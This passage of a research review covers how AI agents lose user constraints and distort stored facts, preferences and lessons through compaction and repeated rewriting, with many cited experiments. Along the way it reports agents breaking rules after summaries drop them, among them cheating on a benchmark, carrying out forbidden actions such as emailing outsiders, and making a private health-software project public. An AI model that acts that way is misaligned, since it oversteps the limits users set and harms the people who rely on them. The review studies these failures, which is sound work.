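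Users can make a running summary slightly more likely to keep a constraint. With the same model and prompt, introducing a constraint as important raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating it also helped, though most of the gain came within ten repetitions.

Wang and colleagues changed the summary prompt to ask explicitly for every continuing constraint to be preserved. Retention in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with a Qwen model, so most constraints were still lost.

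Keeping the constraints separate from the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, check each user message for instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The program added these instructions to a separate list, which compaction never changed, and attached the list to the summary after each compaction. The lists contained between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history, and the answering model complied with 93.4% to 96.3% of them.

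The test was easier for this extractor than conversations with real users would be, because by default every constraint began with "For the rest of this session", which nearly answers the question in the extractor's prompt. The method as described also only adds entries. If a user says to wait for approval and later gives it, the instruction to wait stays on the list, and the agent has to work out which message takes priority.

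### Loss over many compactions

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked rules through much longer sessions. They used ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a working program without its source code and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Three rules against cheating appear only in the opening message. The agent must not copy the original program into its answer, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation.

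A judge model checked each summary for the three rules. On average, 0.92 of them were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. In most of the disagreements, the judge had counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

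The models differed widely:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries with all 3 missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

The losses do not follow the constant-rate formula. If the first compaction removes an average of 0.92 of the three rules, each rule has about a 69% chance of surviving it. Ten compactions at that rate would leave about 3% of the rules, with about 2.9 of the three missing. The tenth summaries were missing an average of 1.93, so they still had more than a third of the rules.

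Mixing models can produce such a curve. Suppose half the runs use a model that keeps each rule with probability 0.5 at each compaction, and half use one that keeps it with probability 0.95. Together they keep nearly 73% of the rules after the first compaction and 30% after ten. If the first rate applied at every compaction, only 4% would remain after ten. The weaker model soon loses almost all its rules, so the average then depends on the better one.

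Differences between models can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 lost more than one rule on average in its first summaries. If it had kept losing rules at a constant rate, the average number lost over a run would have passed 2 within six compactions, but the average over all its summaries was 1.76. Some rules must therefore last longer than others even when one model writes every summary. A rule may be easy to copy once it is in a summary's list of instructions, much as names outlasted figures and quotations in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay.

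The sample also changes along the curve, because only long runs have a tenth or thirtieth summary. At the lowest compaction threshold, Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run across the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. Later averages therefore include fewer runs from Opus 4.6, which kept the most rules. This makes the losses look steeper, so part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may come from the change in the sample. Having fewer Opus 4.6 runs cannot explain why the losses are smaller than the formula predicts, although other differences between short and long runs might.

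Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found a different pattern with project decisions. Their 88-turn conversation contained 20 decisions, each mentioned once and each different from the usual choice. One set a limit of seven retries where three is normal, and another banned Redis after an incident at the client. They then summarised the conversation, added more work, and summarised again. Across five runs of the experiment, an average of 91% of the decisions survived intact after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three.

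Here, the first round overstated how well decisions would survive later ones. If each round had kept 91% of them, 75% would have remained after three. After the first round, no decisions were missing entirely, but 9% survived only in part. After the second, almost none were partly preserved, and 37% had disappeared. A vague version of a decision may have been easier to drop than the original.

An agent that loses one of these decisions will make the usual choice, with no reason to hesitate. A lost fact can be easier to notice. Zahn and Chana also had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and said it did not have the information for the other 12.

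The resulting figure of 60% lost is probably too low. The original facts averaged about 55 characters each, so 3,000 characters would hold only 54 of them in full, or less than 3% of the list. Shorter wording can save some space, but a summary of that length could hardly preserve the 800 separate measurements that a 60% loss would leave. The test also used a single random sample of 20 questions. In another experiment in the same paper, with less severe compression to a twentieth of the original length, none of four models could recall more than 5% of the facts.

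### Why retention can be 17% or 81%

Salle and colleagues also took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents, and used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had given and that were in force just before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a judge from a different company.

This seems to contradict the 17% from CONPACT, but the two tests measured different things:

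| | CONPACT | SWE-chat sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of constraints | 15 written by researchers | 269 stated by users |
| Link to the current task | Usually none | Required for most |
| Position | First user message | Anywhere before the compaction |
| Summariser | Mostly small or open-weight models | Models used in Claude Code |
| Counts as kept if | The summary contains it as an instruction | The summary states or clearly implies it |
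| Mean retention | 17% | 81% |

The real sessions do better in every row. A request for a warning message in an app is part of the task, so a summary of the task will naturally include it. If an instruction to write all numbers as words is inserted into an unrelated conversation, nothing in the surrounding work makes it relevant to the summary.

The breakdown of the 81% supports this. More than a third of the constraints were feature requirements, which describe what to build, and the summaries lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. If a summary omits a feature that the agent has already built, the agent can still find it in the code, but it can't recover an instruction to pause for review that way.

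But the type of constraint doesn't explain everything, since even process instructions survived about 64% of the time. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues, paired with the sessions in which agents had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. These constraints were as real as those in SWE-chat, so the summarising models and the length of their summaries probably account for much of the remaining difference. Neither the 17% nor the 81% figure applies to compaction in general. The figures for process instructions and scope exclusions are the most relevant to whether a prohibition will survive in a current coding agent, although they cover only one compaction.

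### What the losses do to the work

Losing rules had little effect on how well some agents did their tasks. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on ProgramBench and two other benchmarks, one on reproducing machine-learning papers and one on training small models. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores barely changed. Opus 4.6's scores also barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust, scoring 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

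Salle and colleagues attribute the flat scores to the benchmarks' design. The goal never changes, and the agent's progress stays in files it can reread after a compaction. Those files don't contain the rules, but an agent can score well without following the rules. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of whether a compaction method preserves instructions.

They also tried saving the entire history to disk before each compaction and giving the file's location in the summary. No model's scores clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's paper-reproduction score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The experiment measured only task scores, so it doesn't show whether the file would have helped agents follow the rules. An agent would have to open the file to find the rules, and it would have no hint that they existed if the summary left them out.

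Compaction can lower task scores when models are smaller and summaries more frequent. Slipstream, a system built by Chen and colleagues, lets the agent continue for a few steps with its full history while another call writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what those steps relied on and has it repaired if not. On a set of software bugs, with compaction at 6,000 or 8,000 tokens, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 8.8 percentage points compared with ordinary compaction. Running the summary in the background without the check gave no such gain, so unchecked summaries had been causing some of the agent's failures. The check can only protect information that the agent uses almost immediately, so it would not detect that a summary had dropped a rule that becomes relevant 200 steps later.

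It is harder to establish whether losing a rule leads agents to break it. Salle and colleagues note that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, which would rule out compaction as its cause. Their detailed count supports this for only one of the three models, Opus 4.6, where ten of the 12 runs with violations had one before any summary existed. Only one of GPT-5.4's 11 runs with violations and none of GPT-5.3-Codex's ten had one that early, and most of these two models' violations followed a summary that had dropped the rule. But both models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so most violations would likely have followed such a summary even if losing the rules made no difference.

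A better test compares rules that a summary dropped with rules it kept. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a kept rule in 0.3%, but with only 26 violations, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated seven of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). This difference is also too small to show whether dropping a rule makes violations more likely.

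The evidence is much clearer when researchers make sure the rule comes up. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that broke the rule. No model complied while the full history was in context, but after compaction they complied 30% of the time. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen edited the summary by hand. The agent broke the rules in 60% of trials when the summary lacked them and in none when Chen put them back. Swapping summaries between models showed that which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it.

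These results are compatible with violations being rare in ordinary sessions. Half of the constraints that the SWE-chat summaries dropped never became relevant again, so their loss did no visible harm. The danger is greatest when the forbidden action is also the obvious next step, as deleting emails was in Yue's inbox.

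## Stored facts and preferences that change meaning

A faulty entry in a long-term store can mislead an agent in every later session, even on unrelated subjects, whereas a faulty running summary misleads it for only one. In the spicy-food example from Lam and colleagues, a stored entry changes in two different ways. Shortening "mild spicy food" to "spicy food" drops a word, as any summary might. The next version, "loves very spicy food", is longer, so compression can't explain the change. The stronger preference would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps another entry or the model's associations with people who like spicy food.

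Lam and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, not output from a real system. Other researchers have tested related changes with different facts and preferences.

### How an entry loses part of its meaning

Rewriting can alter an entry in at least five ways. The notes of an imaginary restaurant assistant could suffer from all of them:

| Change | What the user says | What the store ends up with |
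|---|---|---|
| Lost degree | "I like mildly spicy food" | Likes spicy food |
| Lost condition | "I like spicy food if there's yoghurt with it" | Likes spicy food |
| Lost date | "I'm enjoying spicy food at the moment" | Likes spicy food |
| Lost scope | "I'd like something spicy for this party" | Likes spicy food |
| Merged entries | "I like Thai food" and, later, "I love very hot salsa" | Loves very hot Thai food |

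The first four statements mean different things but produce the same entry, so a reader can't tell from the entry what is missing. The last row shows one way a preference could become stronger without the model inventing anything outright, by combining two things the user said into a false statement.

The format of the entries makes such losses easy. One extraction prompt in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) instructs a model to turn a conversation into at most 16 concise statements, each labelled as a fact, preference, intention, rule or other. The prompt calls for the complete meaning but provides no separate field for the date or circumstances, so these are kept only if the model includes them in the statement.

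Losing a word of degree can also weaken an entry. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becoming "allergic to peanuts". An agent that reads the shorter version might book a restaurant that keeps peanuts out of the user's dish but uses them elsewhere in the kitchen.

To test for lost conditions, Garg and colleagues wrote short essays containing rules such as "Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation". They then asked whether Sylas would draw one after meditating. A system that had stored only that Sylas draws elaborate maps would wrongly answer yes. Another test checked whether systems could remember several compatible preferences. A user mentions a fedora, a beanie and a bucket hat in separate conversations, then asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather. If the system treats each new hat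 as a correction of the last, it keeps only the most recent one.

None of the four systems tested did best at everything. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of linked items, handled causal relationships well but did very badly at retrieving coexisting facts, while Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. A stronger language model helped little, which suggests that the design of the store was the main limit.

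The most careful measurements concern lost time information. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which hints that the job may be temporary, and "I work at Corvida". Three models wrote a note about each statement. In 210 of 381 pairs (55%), the model turned the first statement into a standing fact, such as "The user works at Corvida", and left the second unchanged, while the reverse never happened.

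Released memory systems made the same change. With DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the notes, Mem0 lost the distinction in 49 of 128 statements, Graphiti in 47 of 95 and Letta in 62 of 90. Even with more explicit wording, Mem0 dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes, usually leaving only a date. These statements came from templates. The loss was less common for statements taken from existing chat collections, occurring in five to nine of about 28 for each of the three models.

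When a model stores "The user is working at Corvida" as "The user works at Corvida", the note is true at the time, but it no longer gives the agent a reason to check later whether the job has ended. Panthi and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 notes that were eight months old and let it either use the remembered fact or ask the user first. It acted without asking on 64% of the notes with "works" and 40% of those with "is working". Kimi K2.6 acted without asking somewhat more often on "is working", and the verb form had little or no effect on other models. The change can therefore make an agent more or less likely to check, depending on the model.

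Instructing models to preserve tense eliminated the loss in two models but made it worse in two others. In an exploratory test, storing the user's own words next to the shortened fact restored the difference in GLM-5.2's behaviour.

Merging facts can create a claim that no one made. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, describe a test conversation in which Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. According to the resulting entry, she is building the academy and her network supports that effort. Liu and Zhao checked 400 entries from two memory-writing programs against the conversations behind them. About a fifth remained unsupported even after a wider search of the conversation history.

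Merging also destroys detail. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test with 500 questions about personal chats. An agent that searched the raw conversations answered 75% to 82% of them correctly, allowing for sampling error. When the system grouped related turns and replaced each group with a summary, accuracy fell to 48%. Removing duplicates alone did no measurable harm, so the loss came from summarising the groups, not from the smaller store.

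### Whether preferences grow stronger

No published experiment seems to measure whether repeated rewriting makes a preference stronger. Researchers could easily test this by writing mild, moderate and strong versions of the same preferences, having a model rewrite each version 20 times, and asking people to rate the strength of the results without telling them which version each came from.

The closest measurement is in Liu and Zhao's study, which followed entries through repeated consolidation. It counted changes in whether an event was planned, uncertain or real, and changes in when it happened:

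| Writing model | Type of change | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Planned, uncertain or real | 16% | 78% |
| Gemma | Timing | 8% | 70% |
| Qwen | Planned, uncertain or real | 12% | 93% |
| Qwen | Timing | 7% | 91% |

These figures are much higher than one would want in a working memory, but they don't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the entries, the writing settings and the range of cited evidence also differed between rounds. Liu and Zhao therefore call the trend descriptive. The rates also don't distinguish plans that became facts from facts that became plans, so they can't show that entries generally get stronger.

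Other evidence is mixed. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that models usually rewrote hedged remarks as confident facts, a problem that falls under unverified claims. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay, however, strong and weak statements both moved towards moderate confidence and muted feeling. If preferences behave the same way, a mild liking might strengthen into a plain liking but go no further, and a passionate one might fade. The first step of the spicy-food example therefore fits how models have behaved, but the second is still a conjecture.

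### Preferences applied to the wrong task

A preference can do harm without getting any stronger if it loses the limits on when it applies. Models also widen claims in other kinds of summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,300 model-written summaries with scientific abstracts and found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries.

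Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, looked for this effect in the notes that models write about users. In an ordinary chat, such as one about organising a garage or planning a dinner menu, a user mentions getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then writes its own memory notes. Four of the five models recorded the trait in at least 99% of cases and the fifth in 78%. One note from GPT-6 Luna also turned the feeling the user had described into an instruction to "use gentle, reassuring language" in answers.

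Later, the user asked about an unrelated decision that involved some risk. Four models were 5 to 14 percentage points more likely to leave out something the user needed to know when they had such a note than when they had none. Part of this increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. When Cahyono compared the same chat with and without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points. The evidence that models record such remarks as lasting traits is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these traits distort later answers.

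A stored preference for short answers had a larger effect. Cahyono added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory and asked five models questions on 100 everyday decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out critical information in 64% of its answers, up from 16%. For the other four models, the rate rose from 4–9% to 12–27%. Most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The models could have kept their answers short without these omissions. For example, when asked where to put a generator, Gemini included the safe distance from the house in a 23-word answer.

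A stored preference can also affect an agent's actions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* with 105 scenarios in which an agent does a professional task by calling a tool, such as a program that merges product catalogues. The agent's memory contains personal habits of the user that are unrelated to the task and show one of five biases: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, or a dislike of supervision. In one scenario, a user who skims novels asks for a merge into a large live catalogue, and the agent chooses a quick validation instead of a comprehensive one.

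To measure the effect, Dabas and colleagues listed the settings that mattered for safety or quality in each task. They then calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{settings that became worse than with no memory}}{\text{all settings that mattered}}$$

If the agent picks weaker validation and a weaker duplicate check but still saves a backup, two of the three settings are worse and *r* is 2/3. Dabas and colleagues averaged this rate over five runs of each scenario, once with biased memories and once with neutral ones of similar length. The difference between the two averages is the excess degradation, which excludes any effect of merely having a memory.

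| | Range across eight models |
|---|---|
| Rate with neutral memories | 0.05–0.12 |
| Rate with biased memories | 0.38–0.83 |
| Excess degradation | 0.33–0.78 |

An earlier abstract of *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* covered seven models and used scores from a model judge, so its figures are not comparable with these.

In the main test, the prompt included every memory word for word, with its personal setting intact. The models had enough information to see that reading habits were irrelevant to a catalogue, but they applied them anyway. Lost scope therefore can't be the whole explanation, since a model can also misuse an entry that has not drifted.

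A second test, with three memory systems (Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem), is closer to semantic drift. A simulated user revealed each habit in a short conversation, and the system decided what to store and retrieve. Dabas and colleagues found that the systems often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive. The agent then received something like an instruction to be quick, with no sign that it came from a chat about novels. The agent's settings were still much worse than with neutral memories.

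The simulated user's script partly caused this. It had the user present the habit as a general outlook, in words chosen to survive summarising. It also had the user limit the request to casual conversation, so a system would have to drop that limit to produce a general directive. The test shows that a preference from private life can affect professional work when a real memory system reuses it, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary conversations.

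The rates in the table are also a deliberate worst case, because a program revised each scenario up to four times to make one model, GPT-5.2, misbehave as much as possible. When Dabas and colleagues swapped the memories between scenarios so that they no longer shared words with the task, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. Shared words such as "quick" therefore explain only part of the effect. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07.

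An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 whose settings matched one of the biases. The researchers copied 50 flagged tools into their test and produced the effect in 42, compared with three of 50 unflagged tools. In one case, an agent made a private code project public even though it contained regulated health software.

### Stale answers from intact records

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* measures state drift, in which an agent acts on an old or incomplete version of a fact, with storage and retrieval removed from the test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received every conversation it needed to answer 306 questions and still got 36 wrong. Judge models from two companies agreed that 16 of the 36 errors were state drift, which is 44% of the errors and about 5% of all questions.

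Many of these failures didn't involve a fact that had changed. One user mentioned once a small fish tank set up for a friend's child, and later talked at length about two others. When asked how many tanks there were, including the child's, the agent answered two instead of three. Ten of the 14 failures on questions that combined several sessions counted as state drift, compared with only two of the eight on questions about an updated fact. Overlooking a briefly mentioned fact seems to have been at least as much of a problem as missing a change.

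State drift made up 63.5% of failures in shopping tasks, 38.5% in search tasks and 19.0% in travel planning, where agents more often misunderstood what they had to provide.

These percentages are probably too high, because they rely on model judges. On a set of 12 deliberately difficult failures, the judge labelled six as state drift, while one human annotator labelled three and the other only one. The judges had already disputed half of the 12 cases, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary failures. Agreement was also close to chance (kappa between 0.00 and 0.09) on why the agent used the wrong fact, such as whether it missed a revision or was distracted by a more prominent fact. The study is therefore good evidence that such failures happen, but weak evidence about their frequency and causes.

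The same researchers wrote 234 long conversations in which they controlled how facts changed and made some figures depend on others. With the whole transcript in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current value for 15% of the questions. The researchers' own memory system, StateMem, raised this to 36%. It keeps outdated entries but marks them as superseded, and it flags any figures calculated from them. Its advantage may be smaller elsewhere, since StateMem and the test target the same kinds of failure. On an existing benchmark, StateMem scored 66%, about the same as reading the full transcript.

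### Telling an update from an error

Suppose a memory store records that a user lives at 14 Mill Road, and a later version gives the address as 41 Mill Road. The user may have moved, or a model may have swapped the digits during a merge. Both cases produce the same two entries, so comparing them can't show which happened. If the digits were swapped, accepting the newer version by default would keep the wrong address.

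Measuring the size of the change doesn't help either. *TrajWiki* (2026) uses embeddings to compare the first and latest versions of its entries. Entries with longer histories tend to differ more from their first versions, but we would expect the same of entries correctly updated with more events.

The original record can show whether a changed entry is a real update. If the user wrote "we've moved to number 41", the change is an update, but if every message gives the address as 14, the new entry has no support. The system may have to search well beyond the passage that an entry cites. In Liu and Zhao's study, the cited passages alone failed to support nearly half of the entries, but a wider search found support for about 60% of those, so checking only the citations would have rejected many correct entries.

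Rejecting a true update can be as harmful as accepting an error. Liu and Zhao gave three models questions that depended on a particular memory entry. Replacing the entry with a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points.

Even a complete record omits a move that the user never mentioned, and it preserves the user's typing errors. Preferences are harder to track, because they often change without the user saying so in any single message. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracked 1,554 histories of what users engaged with over time. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the same interest, and in 13% the interest faded.

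A user who once asked for mild curry might order a slightly hotter dish every month and come to love very spicy food. The store would then go through the same three versions as in the example from Lam and colleagues, but each would be correct, and ghost pepper wings might be a good suggestion. Only the record of what the user said and ordered would distinguish this user from the one in the example, whose taste never changed.

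## Why lessons get worse as they are rewritten

An agent can check a stored fact against what the user said. A lesson such as "start Redis before running the API tests" is harder to check, because it is a prediction that an action will help with tasks the agent hasn't seen yet. The practical test is to compare the agent's performance with and without the lesson. In many experiments, lessons improve performance at first and then get worse as a model revises them.

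### How an agent writes and revises a lesson

A lesson often consists of a strategy and a description of when to use it. In Zhang and colleagues' *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a model receives the current list of lessons and some newly solved tasks with their solutions, then writes a complete replacement for the list. It can keep a lesson, merge several into one, or write a new one, and any lesson it doesn't mention disappears. The model is prompted to replace particular colours and positions with general terms so that the lesson will apply to other tasks.

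The tasks are puzzles in which the agent sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and writes a program for it. Before one update, the store held a single lesson about joining two grids side by side. Both new puzzles involved keeping the objects inside a rectangular frame. The model wrote two detailed lessons about frames and left out the one about joining grids, although nothing in the new puzzles contradicted it.

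A lesson that survives rewriting can still change in content. In another run, the first version of a lesson about frames was that the objects inside might need mirroring, and it included a formula for this. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the last version replaced recolouring with moving all the objects by the same distance.

### Context collapse

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) described a sudden form of this loss in *Agentic Context Engineering* and called it *context collapse*. They studied Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps its lessons in one document and has a model rewrite the whole document after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the document was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to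 57.1%.

The agent scored 63.7% without any lessons, so losing the document should have lowered its score by about three points. Instead, the score fell by almost ten. The remaining 122 tokens may have misled the agent, although this is a single case and some of the difference could be chance.

The same paper describes a milder tendency, *brevity bias*, in which repeated attempts to improve instructions make them short and generic. When models kept revising instructions for writing software tests, the versions converged on lines such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

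*Agentic Context Engineering* proposes a remedy called ACE, which makes small edits instead of rewriting the whole document. ACE keeps a "playbook" of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. After each task, one model call draws lessons from the attempt and another turns them into a few proposed items. An ordinary program merges these into the playbook, so one bad model call can't erase the rest of it. Another step compares the items' embeddings to remove near-duplicates. On agent tasks, ACE beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6%.

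Keeping edits to a playbook small doesn't protect other text that a model derives from it. In a comparison in *SpecForge* (2026), a method based on ACE used its playbook to write descriptions of how parts of a program behave. Its score fell from 0.670 to 0.604 in one step, and after another step it was only slightly above its old level. The playbook was intact, but the method had used it to rewrite every description at once, which made two completely correct ones worse.

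### Performance rises and then falls

Zhang and colleagues, a separate group from the ACE team, followed lessons through many more updates. They used AppWorld, their own grid puzzles (ARC-AGI Stream), and three well-known benchmarks: ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks in a world described in text; ScienceWorld, where it carries out simulated experiments; and WebShop, where it buys products from a simulated online shop. In the central experiments, the model that wrote the lessons saw only successful attempts or correct solutions, so failed attempts or incorrect solutions could not explain bad lessons.

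On ScienceWorld, with four attempts per update, the score peaked at around update 20 and then fell until the test ended at update 100. This happened at every memory size, and the score sometimes ended below that of the same agent without memory. On WebShop, the agent used Agent Workflow Memory, which turns successful attempts into workflows. The agent's success rate was 0.64 when the workflows came from eight examples and 0.20 when they came from 128, the same as with no memory. When the agent received the attempts themselves, more examples did not cause a similar fall.

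One bad entry can cause much of this harm. In a WebShop memory of eight workflows, the last was an instruction to keep clicking to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no explanation of what counted as suitable. With all eight workflows, GPT-5.4-mini bought exactly the right product in 7 of 50 sessions and clicked to the next page 421 times. After the researchers deleted that workflow, the model succeeded in 14 sessions and clicked to the next page 181 times.

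The way a model receives its evidence also affects the quality of its lessons. On ALFWorld, agents did 17 to 38 percentage points worse with lessons from a series of small updates than with lessons written in one pass. Both sets of lessons came from the same attempts, so the updating procedure must have caused the difference.

The most striking result comes from 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The researchers gave the model that wrote the lessons the correct solutions, one puzzle at a time, and went through the whole set repeatedly. After ten rounds, the agent solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles, or 53%. With lessons written from all the puzzles at once, it solved 18. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share the agent failed, but in the results it is roughly the share the agent solved.)

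The fall from 100% to 53% exaggerates the damage, because the experiment used puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those successes were probably luck. Over ten repeats, accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one pass and 55.8% with lessons written through a series of updates, a gap of about 14 points, compared with 42 in the first run.

A larger set of 33 puzzles provides a fairer starting point. These were the puzzles that the model solved without memory in at least half of ten runs:

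| Lessons | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After 1 round | 55.1% | 22 |
| After 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The 33 in the first row only reflects how the researchers selected the puzzles. After one round, the agent never solved a third of the puzzles, but its average accuracy had hardly changed, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons apparently made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. By the tenth round, it solved the 20 puzzles still within its ability only about 64% of the time, so the lessons had become less useful even for those.

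Stronger agents with full control over their memory showed a similar pattern. The researchers let four models inspect, revise and delete their lessons as they liked, and tested them on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

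All four models improved and then declined, but Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory. The measured declines probably overstate the real ones somewhat, because the best score is the highest of several measurements and likely includes some luck that later scores lack. Luck in the best score can't explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below where they started, though a difference of five puzzles out of 50 is weak evidence on its own.

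The same caution applies to the researchers' test of seven published memory systems. Each system's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting. ACE fell the most, by 50 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, but by only 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5. Longer prompts don't explain the pattern, because accuracy fell by less than four points when the researchers padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens.

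### Which part of an update does the damage

An update could make a memory worse in three ways. The model may lose information when it first turns an example into a lesson. The lessons already in the store may influence how it interprets new examples. Or it may damage old lessons by editing them. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change during each update, then measured accuracy after 400 updates of one puzzle each:

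| What the model could do with earlier lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read, edit and delete them (the default) | 43.2% |
| Read them, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Read and delete them, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Not see them, only add new ones | 70.0% |
| No lessons: the agent received the solved puzzles | 76.6% |

With no memory at all, accuracy was 38.6%. The gap between the default and the solved puzzles is 33.4 points. If we leave out the variant that could delete lessons and go through the other rows in order, the gap divides like this:

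$$33.4 = \underbrace{6.8}_{\text{editing in place}} + \underbrace{20.0}_{\text{seeing earlier lessons}} + \underbrace{6.6}_{\text{first compression}}$$

By this count, seeing earlier lessons does the most damage. Yet the researchers conclude that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step.

Their conclusion makes sense only in light of the variant that could add and delete lessons but not edit them. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could add, edit and delete lessons, and 50.0% when it could only add them. That comparison understates the benefit of banning edits, because the add-only model also lost the ability to delete. Restoring deletion raised accuracy to 64.0%, so banning edits alone produced a gain of 20.8 points over the original 43.2%.

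If that step comes first, 6.0 points are left for hiding the earlier lessons and 6.6 for the first compression. But the 6.0 points also combine two changes, because a model can't delete lessons it can't see. Editing accounts for 6.8 points in one order and 20.8 in the other, and neither figure is its true share.

The figures are also uncertain. The default score had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across ten runs, as large as the first step, and the paper reports no standard deviation for the three variants. After 100 updates, the default scored 51.8%, compared with 48.0% for the version that could only add lessons. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the earlier lessons lowered accuracy instead of raising it. Banning edits while allowing deletion had a more consistent benefit. That variant scored 66.0% with eight puzzles per update, compared with 47.8% for the default.

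Most of the 6.6 points attributed to the first compression may instead come from losing program code. The agent scored 76.6% with examples that included code and 70.4% with examples that described the solutions in words. The second score is almost the same as the 70.0% it scored with lessons written without access to earlier ones.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, isolated the effect of rewriting by removing new evidence. They gave six models skills written by experts and asked each model to find problems in a skill and improve it, 30 times in a row, without seeing any tasks or results. They then tested agents on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks ranging from natural science to office work. On average, the pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after 30, so nearly half of the drop came from the first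 rewrite. On two other benchmarks, in logic and medical calculation, agents did no better with the final versions than with no skill.

To find out what had disappeared, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills of its own on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. The expert's items that appeared in all ten survived the 30 rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for those that appeared in none. So the rewriting mainly removed what the model would not have written by itself, and that content is the main reason to use an expert's skill. Restoring those items recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items. These results fit the prediction from iterated learning that repeated rewriting moves a text towards what the writer already expects.

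The experiment probably overstates how fast skills decay in practice, because it forced a rewrite every round whether or not the skill had a problem. An agent doing real tasks also sees the results, and can sometimes use them to correct a bad edit.

### How lessons lose touch with the tasks

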